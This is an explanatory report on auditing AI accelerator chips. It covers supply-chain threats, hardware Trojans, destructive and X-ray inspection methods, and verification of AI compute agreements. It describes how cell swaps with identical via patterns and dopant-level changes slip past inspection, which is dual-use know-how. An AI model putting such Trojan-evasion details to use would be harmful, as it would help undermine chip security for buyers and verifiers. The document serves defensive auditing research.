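# Independent hardware verification labs for AI chips: what auditing accelerator silicon would require

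## What an audit of an AI chip is meant to establish

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them (inference). The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA. An audit of such a chip is an examination by someone independent of both its maker and its owner. The auditor may open the chip and image its circuits under an electron microscope, read the low-level software that runs on it, or test how it reports its identity and condition.

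Two kinds of client have reason to want an AI chip audited. A company or government that buys chips from abroad may fear that the maker has hidden something in them. A government that has an agreement with a rival about AI computing may fear that the rival has tampered with chips that are supposed to report their own use. These fears call for different tests because of what an accelerator contains and how many parties handle it.

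### Inside an accelerator

NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, Rubin, can serve as an example. Its package, the sealed unit that goes onto a circuit board, holds two large dies, each a single piece of silicon that carries a circuit. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026) reports that the two dies have 336 billion transistors in total and that a high-speed link joins them into one processor. Each die covers around 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a factory can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The dies therefore have roughly 210 million transistors per square millimetre. The package also holds eight stacks of memory, which have a further 2.5 trillion transistors according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Each stack contains twelve memory dies, so an auditor who wanted to see all the silicon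 in one package would have to open about a hundred dies.

A factory builds a die in layers, with the transistors at the bottom, in the silicon itself. Designers assemble the circuit from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks of transistors, such as logic gates, from a library. Layers of metal wiring above the cells determine which cell feeds which. Swapping a single cell can change what the circuit computes, and a deliberate, hidden change of this sort is called a hardware Trojan. To look for one directly, an auditor usually has to remove the layers one at a time and image each, a process called delayering, which destroys the chip.

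The most important part of the die for a security audit may be a small one that does no AI arithmetic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this part works on NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator two generations older than Rubin, and described three control processors. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the manufacturer's signature on the software for the GPU System Processor, which then sets up the chip and manages its resources. The Secure Processor, as far as they could tell, produces the chip's signed reports about itself. Much of the software on these processors, called firmware, is bundled with NVIDIA's driver releases and can change with them, so a firmware audit applies only to the version examined.

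All of these checks depend on a root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the secret key behind its other security claims. On the H100, this key is unique to each chip and stored in fuses that the manufacturer burns into the silicon. The chip derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the second key to sign an attestation, a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs.

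The chip package is mounted on a board, which sits in a rack with other hardware. NVIDIA's largest standard Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) describes the processors, network chips and switches designed to work with them. An accelerator could pass every test and still send its data to a network chip that nobody has examined.

### From logic design to the data centre

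Engineers first write the chip's logic as code. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of standard cells and their connections, and then into a layout, a drawing of every layer. The layout and the logic description behind it make up the design files. The layout usually goes to the factory, called a foundry, in a format named GDSII. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto silicon. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes Rubin using its N3P process.

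*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), divides a chip's life into seven stages and lists the known attacks at each. The table adapts that scheme to an accelerator.

| Step | Who handles the product | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Design house, sellers of ready-made blocks and design software | Add an undeclared circuit |
| Layout | Design house, supplier of the standard cells | Alter the inside of a cell |
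| Hand-off and masks | Anyone with access to the files | Swap one cell for another, redraw a wire |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Change the layout or the chemistry of the transistors |
| Testing and packaging | Test houses, packaging firms, memory makers | Falsify test results, substitute a component |
| Provisioning (loading keys and settings) | Maker or contractor | Install weak keys, keep copies, leave a protected function open |
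| Assembly and shipping | Server makers, distributors, carriers | Add a part to the board, replace firmware |
| Use and repair | Owner, data-centre staff, repair firms | Load other firmware, exchange parts, attack the root of trust |

The later rows involve many companies. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, says that up to ten parties may gain access to a chip between fabrication and delivery. NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal year 2026 lists equipment makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers, so the firm that runs an accelerator may never have dealt with the firm that designed it.

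*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the designer as a greater threat than the manufacturer. It scores the danger of a Trojan at ten out of ten when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all conspire, eight without the manufacturer, and six without the designer. The scores only rank the scenarios and are not measurements of risk. In the paper's reasoning, a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testing will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze in extra hardware, which is easier to spot.

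The second half of that argument now looks weaker. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) showed that swapping one standard cell for another from the same library can be enough to insert a Trojan. Such a swap adds no hardware, and one person with access to the files could make it without the rest of the foundry knowing.

Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a Trojan into the die once the chip is in its package, but other kinds of tampering remain possible at later stages. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of tampering with sensors, lists assemblers and maintenance staff who replace components or alter the board as possible attackers. Firmware is even more exposed. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) places unauthorised firmware changes mainly in programming, repair and refurbishment,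 where legitimate reprogramming can hide them.

### Conformity, hidden function, resistance

An auditor can ask three questions about an AI chip. The first is conformity, or whether the chip matches its design. Answering it requires a golden reference, which is a design file or a trusted sample to compare with the suspect chip. The second is hidden function, or whether the design does anything undeclared. The third is resistance, or whether the chip's protections withstand an attack. Research on real designs and products suggests that a good answer to the hardest of these questions would not settle the others.

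A chip can conform to its golden reference and still contain a hardware Trojan. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a supplier who alters the inside of a library cell before the designer uses it, while keeping the cell's normal behaviour. If the golden reference contains the same altered cell, the chip will match it perfectly.

Dorschel and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the design is assumed to be trustworthy. They added a backdoor to Ibex, a processor core with public source code, by replacing cells with others that looked the same in the available microscope images. The backdoor raises a user's privileges. A reviewer could read every line of the Ibex code without finding it, because the cells are replaced after the code is written.

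The H100's confidential-computing mode, which should keep a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine, provides an example for resistance. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GPU System Processor are encrypted in transit, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping is in plain text, so an operator could follow the status of commands and possibly reorder or repeat them. They reported this to NVIDIA. This kind of weakness is part of the design, so every faithfully manufactured chip would have it, and it could arise without anyone intending it.

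Whether a chip has hidden functions is the hardest of these questions to answer, because a function can be called undeclared only by comparison with a list of declared ones. Gu and colleagues also scanned the control registers that the H100 exposes to its host computer. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has published no full account of what the registers do. They may all serve ordinary management, but an outsider has no way to tell.

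An official test of AI chips already exists, but it is much narrower than this kind of audit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US exporter who wants case-by-case review of a licence to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China must have an independent American laboratory test them before shipment. The laboratory may choose a representative sample, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It must confirm the technical capabilities in the licence application, and the figures named in the rule are processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The bureau's announcement referred to verifying "performance and security", but those figures don't establish security, since a chip with a backdoor can still run at the declared speed.

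### The buyer and the verifier

A buyer's main concerns are conformity and hidden function, and the suspect is the maker or a government with influence over the maker. Switching suppliers seldom solves the problem. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a few companies, including NVIDIA in design and TSMC in fabrication, dominate the supply chain, and that most of them are in countries allied with the United States. The buyer has an advantage because the suspect must have acted before delivery. A Trojan in the design or the masks will be in every chip made from them, so the buyer can destroy a few chips from a shipment in testing and learn something about the rest.

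An audit must establish something different under an agreement on AI computing. The party whose compliance is in question is usually called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report how much computation they have done, which other chips they are connected to, or where they are, and they expect some owners to have strong incentives to evade these functions. The verifier's suspect is therefore the owner, who keeps the chips for years in a private building and can tamper with any of them after the factory inspection. Opening a new chip from the production line can't show whether the owner has done so. The verifier needs to know how hard the reporting function is to defeat, and then whether each installed chip is still in its original state.

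Current accelerators offer a verifier little. Gu and colleagues' threat model for the H100's confidential mode excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the connections inside, because this is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. But a state that owns thousands of chips can accept losing some. The H100 does contain counters that track its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges them weak against a hostile owner because they exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari argues that the sensible standard is tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, rather than a chip that no state could ever break.

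The same device can raise both fears. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical part of a longer study, propose an added security processor that would check an accelerator's work against agreed rules. Their design goals include resisting owners who try to get around the rules and having no backdoor for surveillance or control. A prover asked to install such a processor is in the buyer's position and will want its own audit first. Petrie and Aarne also require that the device contain no deliberate flaws for insiders to exploit. That requirement matters most where the prover's own industry makes the chips, because the maker and owner may then work together. The verifier then has to ask all three audit questions about the same chip.

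### What the auditor has to work with

What an audit can establish also depends on the maker's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can measure a purchased chip's behaviour, delayer it, inspect any publicly available firmware files, and compare specimens. Comparison will expose a chip that differs from the others but, as Flashbots observes, not a Trojan that all of them carry.

The next level of access is documentation of the registers, firmware and security architecture, which the auditor can check against what the chip does. Without such documentation, Gu and colleagues had to combine experiments with white papers, patents, a conference talk, a forum post and the open parts of NVIDIA's driver. The talk and the patents assigned attestation to different control processors, and the technical details remained unclear.

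At the fullest level of access, the auditor also receives the design files and the firmware's source code. The auditor needs these to compare the chip with what its designers intended. Firmware source code is most useful with a reproducible build, a compilation process that lets anyone turn the same source into exactly the same binary, because the auditor can then confirm that the firmware on the chip was built from the source under review.

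No accelerator company could grant all of this access alone. Foundries' confidentiality agreements cover the details of their processes and cells, as well as layouts made with them, and other firms license out blocks of the design on similar terms. The most advanced process Flashbots found with openly published details was a 130-nanometre one, many generations behind the process TSMC uses for Rubin. As a compromise, Flashbots suggests that a foundry admit a few selected examiners, who would state publicly that the layout follows from the netlist and that images of the chip match the layout. Flashbots concedes that letting the foundry choose its own examiners is a drawback. The examiners would also have to trust the standard cells in the foundry's library, unless someone had audited the library too.

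## Opening chips and comparing them with their design files

The most direct way to check that a chip was built as designed is to open it and compare its circuit with the design files. An auditor can examine only the layer that holds the transistors, which is quicker, or take the die apart layer by layer and trace the wiring as well. Both methods destroy the chip. Most of the techniques come from failure analysis, the branch of engineering that finds out why chips break.

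### From a sealed package to a picture of every cell

The transistors lie beneath all the wiring, so the shortest route to them is from the back of the die. The auditor first has to remove the die from its package. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, and a milling machine can remove the metal lid from a package that holds several dies, according to *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026).

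The back of the die is solid silicon, too thick for a microscope's electrons to get through, so the auditor has to thin it. A bare die is not flat, and its curvature changes as material comes off. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) describes a polishing machine that keeps measuring the curvature and adjusts to it. The machine polishes until only one or two micrometres of silicon remain, and a chemical etch can remove the rest.

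A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across the exposed layer and forms an image from the electrons that come back. At a useful magnification, each image covers only a small area, so the microscope records the die as a grid of overlapping images, which software stitches together.

The lab must align the mosaic with the layout before comparing them. The mosaic is a mirror image of the layout because it shows the die from behind, and small stitching errors distort it. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) found in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* that their mosaics had become slightly trapezoidal, so they had to correct the perspective as well as shift, rotate and scale the images. The design file gives the position and type of every cell, so once the mosaic is aligned, software can cut out each cell.

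The comparison depends mostly on vias, the vertical metal connections between a cell and the wiring above it, which appear as bright dots in the images. Their number and arrangement differ between most types of cell. Filler cells only plug gaps in the layout and have no vias, so vias where the design has a filler suggest that someone has added a working cell. The software compares the picture of each working cell with a reference picture of the same cell type and flags any that differ.

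### Forty planted changes

Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips that one of them had designed for doctoral research, so they had both the design files and the finished silicon. A "red team" planted changes and a "blue team" looked for them without knowing where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody could alter the finished chips. Changing the files instead of the chips makes little difference, since the software only checks for mismatches between the two.

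Each file had ten changes at random positions. According to the record of the team's published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), four involved fillers and six swapped one working cell for another of the same size. The chips came from four technology nodes, or manufacturing generations, which are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced technology.

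| Node | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | about 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | about 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | about 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | about 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. All three misses were swaps of working cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of them, and a single speck could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, according to the university. The team expected a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips to improve the results. The detection software itself took only two to five hours per chip.

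This is good evidence that the method can find small changes in real silicon. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch a determined adversary, because the red team chose its swaps at random, while an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. The procedure also takes considerable effort, and one of the researchers told COMPAMED, a trade fair, that it is worthwhile only where there is already a concrete suspicion. Rival governments entering an agreement would presumably have that suspicion from the start.

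### Cells that look alike

The misses at 28 nm could have come from poor images or from the cells themselves. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to find out which. For each type of cell they took 50 examples, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave a clean map of where the vias should be. They then laid the maps of two types over each other and calculated a score:

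score = 1 − (matched vias ÷ all vias in both cells)

The score ranges from 0, when the two maps are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, so the score is 0.25.

The same maps can be used to detect swaps. The software flags a cell when another type's map fits it better than the map of the type named in the design. This method found all 24 swapped working cells, including the three the earlier method missed. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where it misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The earlier method raised six on that chip, so a laboratory would benefit from having both.

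Better analysis could therefore make the original experiment work. But all four cell libraries contained cells with different functions whose via maps were identical or nearly so. At 28 nm, five pairs had identical via maps. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and in the 65 nm library the closest pair scored 0.03. Most of these pairs are logical opposites. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes the value on unchanged. In the 28 nm library, some inverters and buffers have their vias in the same places, so a sharper image of the vias cannot tell them apart.

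The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor took only three swaps in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version, which shows how little an attacker may need to change. They never had the altered processor manufactured, and they concede that the backdoor would become apparent once an ordinary program used a privilege it should not have. Hiding it behind a trigger would take considerably more changes. The result is still strong evidence about inspection, because the cells involved are in the same published images that the blue team had searched.

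Designers can fix this problem before manufacture with little effect on the chip. Design software can exclude particular cells, and there are usually other ways to build the same logic. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm, the chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but no cell in the design would look like it, so an inspector could spot the swap. Dorschel and colleagues also call on foundries to make it a design rule that no two cell types share a via pattern.

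Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room to add circuits, but that is hard to do completely. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the 7 nm node in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to harden chip layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some openings.

For a chip that already exists, the auditor can at least count the look-alike cells that a via comparison leaves unchecked, because the design files show where each one is. On the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues' counts for the nine types add up to about 9,600 cells, or 0.7% of the total. The auditor could concentrate electrical tests on those in security circuits.

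### Changes in the doping

An attacker inside the foundry may not need to swap cells. Transistors work because manufacturers dope the silicon, which means adding small amounts of other elements to it. One kind of dopant gives the silicon mobile electrons, and another leaves it short of them. Changing the kind used in a transistor can change what the circuit does without changing its shape.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, demonstrated the danger on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Their version reduced the security of its 128-bit random numbers to a level the attacker could choose, yet it passed the built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. Every layer of wiring matched the original. Becker and colleagues thought special equipment might reveal the doping,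 but that checking it across millions of small transistors "seems impractical".

The first part of that judgement soon proved right. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the two kinds of dopant can be made visible with an electron microscope or a focused ion beam, a similar instrument that scans with charged atoms. The technique relied on passive voltage contrast, in which differences in electrical behaviour appear as differences in brightness. The demonstration used a dedicated test chip whose circuits differed only in their doping.

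It is less clear how well this would work across a large commercial chip. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* includes an image with visible doping contrast across an area about 800 micrometres square on an AMD Opteron, a commercial processor. An accelerator die has more than a thousand times that area. The technique needed also depends on which part of the transistor was altered. According to *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019), voltage contrast reveals altered doping at the two ends of a transistor, the source and the drain. Detecting altered doping in the channel between them requires a more expensive technique that records the faint light transistors give off as they switch.

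Dorschel and colleagues expect that making dopant-sensitive images of uniform quality across a whole die would take an enormous amount of microscope time and destroy a great many chips. They note that the images could in principle also distinguish some of the look-alike cells. For now, an auditor could reasonably use them on a small circuit, such as the random number generator that makes a chip's keys, and would have to report the doping elsewhere as unchecked.

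### Following the wires

A chip can have every cell in the right place and still have altered wiring between two of them. An image of the transistor layer does not show this change, so the auditor has to delayer the chip to find it.

Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual process. The laboratory often begins by cutting one specimen in half to measure the thickness and material of each layer. It then removes the layers of a second specimen one at a time, using polishing, liquid chemicals, or a beam of ions that knocks atoms off the surface. The surface has to stay flat throughout, and the operator has to stop before damaging the next layer. After removing each layer, the laboratory images the whole exposed surface with the microscope.

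Software stitches together the image tiles of each layer and stacks the layers so that every via meets the right wires. It then marks which pixels belong to a wire, a via or a transistor, and traces the connections between cells. This produces a netlist like the one the layout was made from.

An auditor who has the layout can compare each layer of the chip with its drawing and may not need the netlist. Without the design files, recovering the netlist is the only way to learn from the silicon what the circuit is.

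Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. Residue from polishing can hide a wire, and two thin wires close together can look like one, which puts a false connection into the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. Vashistha and colleagues say the process consumes tens of chips, because a laboratory ruins many while it works out how to remove each layer.

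The published research is also hard to build on. Of the 187 papers in the review, only 30 had released tools, images or other materials, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of those. Owners of chip designs seldom let researchers publish images of them, so methods that work on one laboratory's images often fail on another's.

### How long a full die would take

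Imaging time is the main obstacle to applying these methods to an accelerator. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image 0.962 mm² at 28 nm, or about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years, to image a single layer of an 814 mm² die, which is close to the size of each of the two dies in Rubin.

The estimate is rough, because imaging time depends on the microscope's settings as well as on the chip. Imaging would take 14 months at the team's rate for the 65 nm chip and almost five years at its rate for the 40 nm chip. Vashistha and colleagues measured the effect of the settings on a die 1.5 mm square. A complete scan took from six seconds to 265 hours, depending on how large a window the microscope covered and how long the beam stayed on each pixel. The fastest scans were too blurred to reveal changes.

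Reviewing false alarms would also take longer. At the false-alarm rate of Dorschel and colleagues' method on the 28 nm chip, an 814 mm² die would produce about 77,000 false alarms. If a person needed one minute to review each, the work would take almost 1,300 hours.

Finer nodes make the problem worse because smaller features need smaller pixels, and halving pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. If a chip like Rubin needed pixels one nanometre wide and the beam spent two microseconds on each, the scan would take 23 days per square millimetre and about 52 years for the die.

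Multi-beam microscopes could cut much of this time because they scan many small areas at once. One commercial model has 91 beams, which in the ideal case would reduce the three and a half years to two weeks and the 52 years to about seven months. A laboratory could also divide the die among several microscopes, each working on a different specimen. These figures cover only one layer. Full delayering repeats the scan for every layer of wiring, although the upper layers have wider wires and need less magnification.

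It is also unclear whether the methods would work on such a chip at any speed. Among papers on recovering circuits from chips, Karadağ and colleagues found 40 that named the node studied. Most covered nodes between 180 and 28 nm. Only four dealt with FinFETs, the upright transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012 and that TSMC still uses in N3P, the process for Rubin. None dealt with the gate-all-around transistors that began to replace FinFETs around 2022. Government agencies and specialised companies may be able to do more than they publish. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that look-alike cells become more common as nodes shrink, though they had only one library at 28 nm and none below it.

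Stacked dies add work because they cover one another. Rubin's two large dies sit side by side, so a laboratory can reach the back of each. In a stack, such as Rubin's memory, the auditor has to grind through one die to reach the next, or use another package for it.

Backside power wiring could undermine the quick method. Some of the newest processes move the wires that supply current from the top of the die to the underside of the transistors. N3P does not, but a successor to Rubin may use a process that does. The auditor would then have to remove metal layers from the back of the die before seeing any transistors.

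An auditor with limited time could image only the parts of the die that matter most for security. If the processors that check firmware and sign attestations occupied 5 mm², one microscope working at the 28 nm rate would cover their transistor layer in about eight days. The maker would have to disclose where these processors are, and the auditor would miss a Trojan elsewhere on the die. X-ray and infrared imaging, which can leave the chip intact, might help the auditor choose which areas to image with the microscope.

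### Why a perfect match leaves hidden function untested

Even if a laboratory overcame these difficulties and found every transistor and wire where the design files put it, the match would show only that the foundry made what the designer sent, including any undeclared functions. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assumed that the design was benign, so neither experiment tested for such functions.

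This kind of check depends little on what a circuit does. The design files that Puschner and colleagues released contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type, with no wiring, but together with the images they are enough to run the comparison. In a negotiation, a maker might agree to hand over such a stripped file when it would never release the full design. The auditor would still need some assurance that the stripped file came from the real design.

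In both studies, the software's reference pictures or maps for each type of cell came from the chip under examination, which leaves another gap. If a supplier had altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would match and the software would flag none of them. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the maps could come from the foundry's library data instead, which would expose the altered cell unless the library also contained the change.

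To look for hidden functions in the silicon, the auditor has to recover the netlist and then work out what it does. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as exploratory, with no fixed order of steps. Analysts group the cells into modules, compare the modules with known ones, and trace the data paths and their control logic. With a complete reconstruction, the auditor could formally check the circuit's behaviour. On a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors, an auditor would more realistically examine a few chosen blocks, or ask the maker for the logic description and start from there. Even an auditor who fully understood the circuit would still not know what the firmware does.

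## Imaging chips without destroying them

Delayering destroys the chip it examines, but buyers and verifiers mostly care about the chips that go into the data centre. A method that could image a chip and leave it working would therefore be very valuable. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that no known non-destructive technique can do this for the most advanced chips, which have tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. They say this limits even a state with extensive resources, but they make an exception for much simpler chips with larger features.

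If they are right, rivals who want to verify an agreement can either jointly supervise the production of advanced chips, which would expose trade secrets, or keep such chips out of the part of the system that everyone has to trust. Physicists who image chips with X-rays have been more optimistic. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) expected improvements over the next few years to make it possible to map entire chips within hours, after which "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide".

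### How X-rays can picture a circuit

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can reach wiring and transistors that an electron microscope sees only after someone has removed the layers above. But no available X-ray lens can resolve the smallest structures on a chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The institute, a Swiss research centre, uses ptychography, which replaces the lens with computation.

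The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring the size of a building in which fast electrons give off intense radiation. They must be coherent, with their waves in step. The beam lights a small spot on the chip, and the structures inside scatter the waves, which reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A detector several metres away records the pattern of bright and dark areas. The stage then moves the chip by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the last.

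This overlap makes the calculation possible. The detector measures the brightness of the X-rays but not their phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so many different structures could have produced any single pattern. But each piece of the circuit contributes to several overlapping patterns, so software can search for the structure that fits all of them. The result is a flat view through the chip from one direction. The researchers rotate the chip, repeat the scan at each angle and combine the views into a three-dimensional image, as a hospital CT scanner does.

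Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, imaged part of a 40 nm microcontroller from 240 angles at a synchrotron in Hamburg. They scanned 2,116 spots at each angle, producing about half a million patterns for an area roughly 42 micrometres square.

### Four nanometres, on a very small sample

The team at the Paul Scherrer Institute imaged a computer chip at 15 nm resolution in 2017, then made little progress for several years. They eventually noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns, which meant the X-ray beam was wobbling. They installed a faster detector and took many short exposures at each spot instead of one long one. Software worked out where the beam had been in each exposure and combined the exposures in which it was at the same position. The team calls this burst ptychography.

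With this method, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024 on part of a commercial chip made at the 7 nm node. The image showed individual transistors. The team used a new reconstruction method that can handle samples up to ten times thicker than the usual depth of field allows. They collected data at 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times faster than before. A resolution element is the smallest block of material the image can distinguish, here a cube about 4 nm on each side.

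This result shows that X-rays can resolve the transistors of an advanced chip. The X-rays left the sample intact, but the team had already ruined the chip by cutting that sample out with an ion beam. The sample was a pillar less than five micrometres across, mounted on a pin. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At 14,000 elements a second, that covers about 130 cubic micrometres.

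A variant called laminography avoids the cutting. The X-rays at the Swiss Light Source, the institute's synchrotron, penetrated only about 30 micrometres, so they could not cross a whole chip from edge to edge. Levi, Aeppli and their collaborators tilted the chip so that the beam passed through it at a slant, then rotated it in its own plane. They imaged a 16 nm chip this way at a resolution of 19 nm. In an early test, they put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest layer of wiring, and the flaw was obvious when they compared the file with the image. This is encouraging, but the testers knew where the single change was, while Puschner and colleagues' blue team had to find 40 changes without being told their locations.

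Because the slanted beam never crosses the chip edge-on, the scan misses some information about depth. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that features along the depth direction remained ambiguous even after an intensive scan.

Imaging a chip without cutting it can still leave it unusable. A die 0.3 mm thick, tilted at the 61 degrees the team used, would put about 0.6 mm of silicon in the beam's path, or 20 times the penetration depth. A lab would first have to take the die out of its package and grind away most of the silicon. More energetic X-rays go deeper, but Gruen and colleagues used X-rays of twice the energy and still thinned their chip from the back.

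### How long a whole die would take

At the 2024 experiment's speed of 14,000 4-nm cubes a second, imaging one large accelerator die would take roughly 290,000 years. This assumes a die of 814 mm² imaged to a depth of 10 micrometres, which takes in the transistors and the wiring above them. That volume is 8.14 billion cubic micrometres, each containing about 15.6 million of the cubes, for a total of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷.

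Doubling the width of each cubic element makes the image coarser and divides the number of elements by eight. The table uses an assumed constant rate of 14,000 elements a second.

| Resolution | Elements in the die | Time at one instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 290,000 years |
| 10 nm | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18,000 years |
| 20 nm | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 years |
| 100 nm | 8.1 × 10¹² | 18 years |
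| 500 nm | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 54 days |

The lower rows of the table probably underestimate scan times. Levi and Aeppli report that a 500 nm laminography scan of a square 0.3 mm on a side took 30 hours. At that pace, a full die would take 31 years rather than the table's 54 days. Their 19 nm scan covered an area 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours. If that area was square, the full die would take about 3,500 years, which is much closer to the table's figure. Both scans used older equipment, but the comparison suggests that coarser scans save less time than the table's arithmetic implies.

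Computing would be a smaller obstacle. Gruen and colleagues needed 35 hours on one NVIDIA H200 to reconstruct their region, where selected edges were sharp to about 23 nm. Reconstructing 814 mm² in regions of that size would take about 16 million GPU-hours, or a little over two months on 10,000 GPUs.

For now, ptychography suits small regions chosen in advance. In a week at the 2024 rate, an auditor could image a square about seven micrometres on a side at 4 nm resolution. At Rubin's average density, that square would contain around 11,000 transistors. If the security processors occupied 5 mm², imaging them at the same rate would take almost 1,800 years.

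### Brighter sources and better scanning

Imaging speed depends mainly on how many X-rays reach the sample. The Swiss Light Source has since had a major upgrade, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes entirely new optics for coherent imaging there and a fast shutter to cope with the expected power. Physics Today reported that the upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. A fortyfold gain would reduce the 290,000 years to about 7,200. The square that can be imaged in a week would grow to 47 micrometres on a side and contain about 460,000 transistors, which might be enough for a small circuit that generates or stores keys.

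Levi and Aeppli looked further ahead, to a 10,000-fold increase from better synchrotrons and optics. If speed rose in proportion, a 4 nm image of the die would still take 29 years. They also predicted that a one-square-centimetre chip would then take less than 30 hours to scan at 250 nm, which implies about ten days for the accelerator die. Such a scan could show large blocks and thick wires but no logic gates. After the 2024 result, Levi said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that with a few upgrades there was "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. That seems plausible for a small circuit, but scan time remains a barrier for a whole accelerator.

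Levi, Aeppli and their co-authors now acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. Factories build chips in flat layers, so a chip's structure differs between the vertical and horizontal directions. The group proposes designing the scan around this difference, which would reduce the data and the X-ray dose it needs, though the paper gives no figure for the gain. The dose matters if anyone hopes to use the chip again, because radiation can damage it, and a brighter beam would shorten the scan without lowering the dose.

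Harack and colleagues' claim therefore holds in practice for whole chips. It needs qualifying for small parts of a chip, where X-rays can already resolve the transistors, though usually only after someone has cut or thinned the chip.

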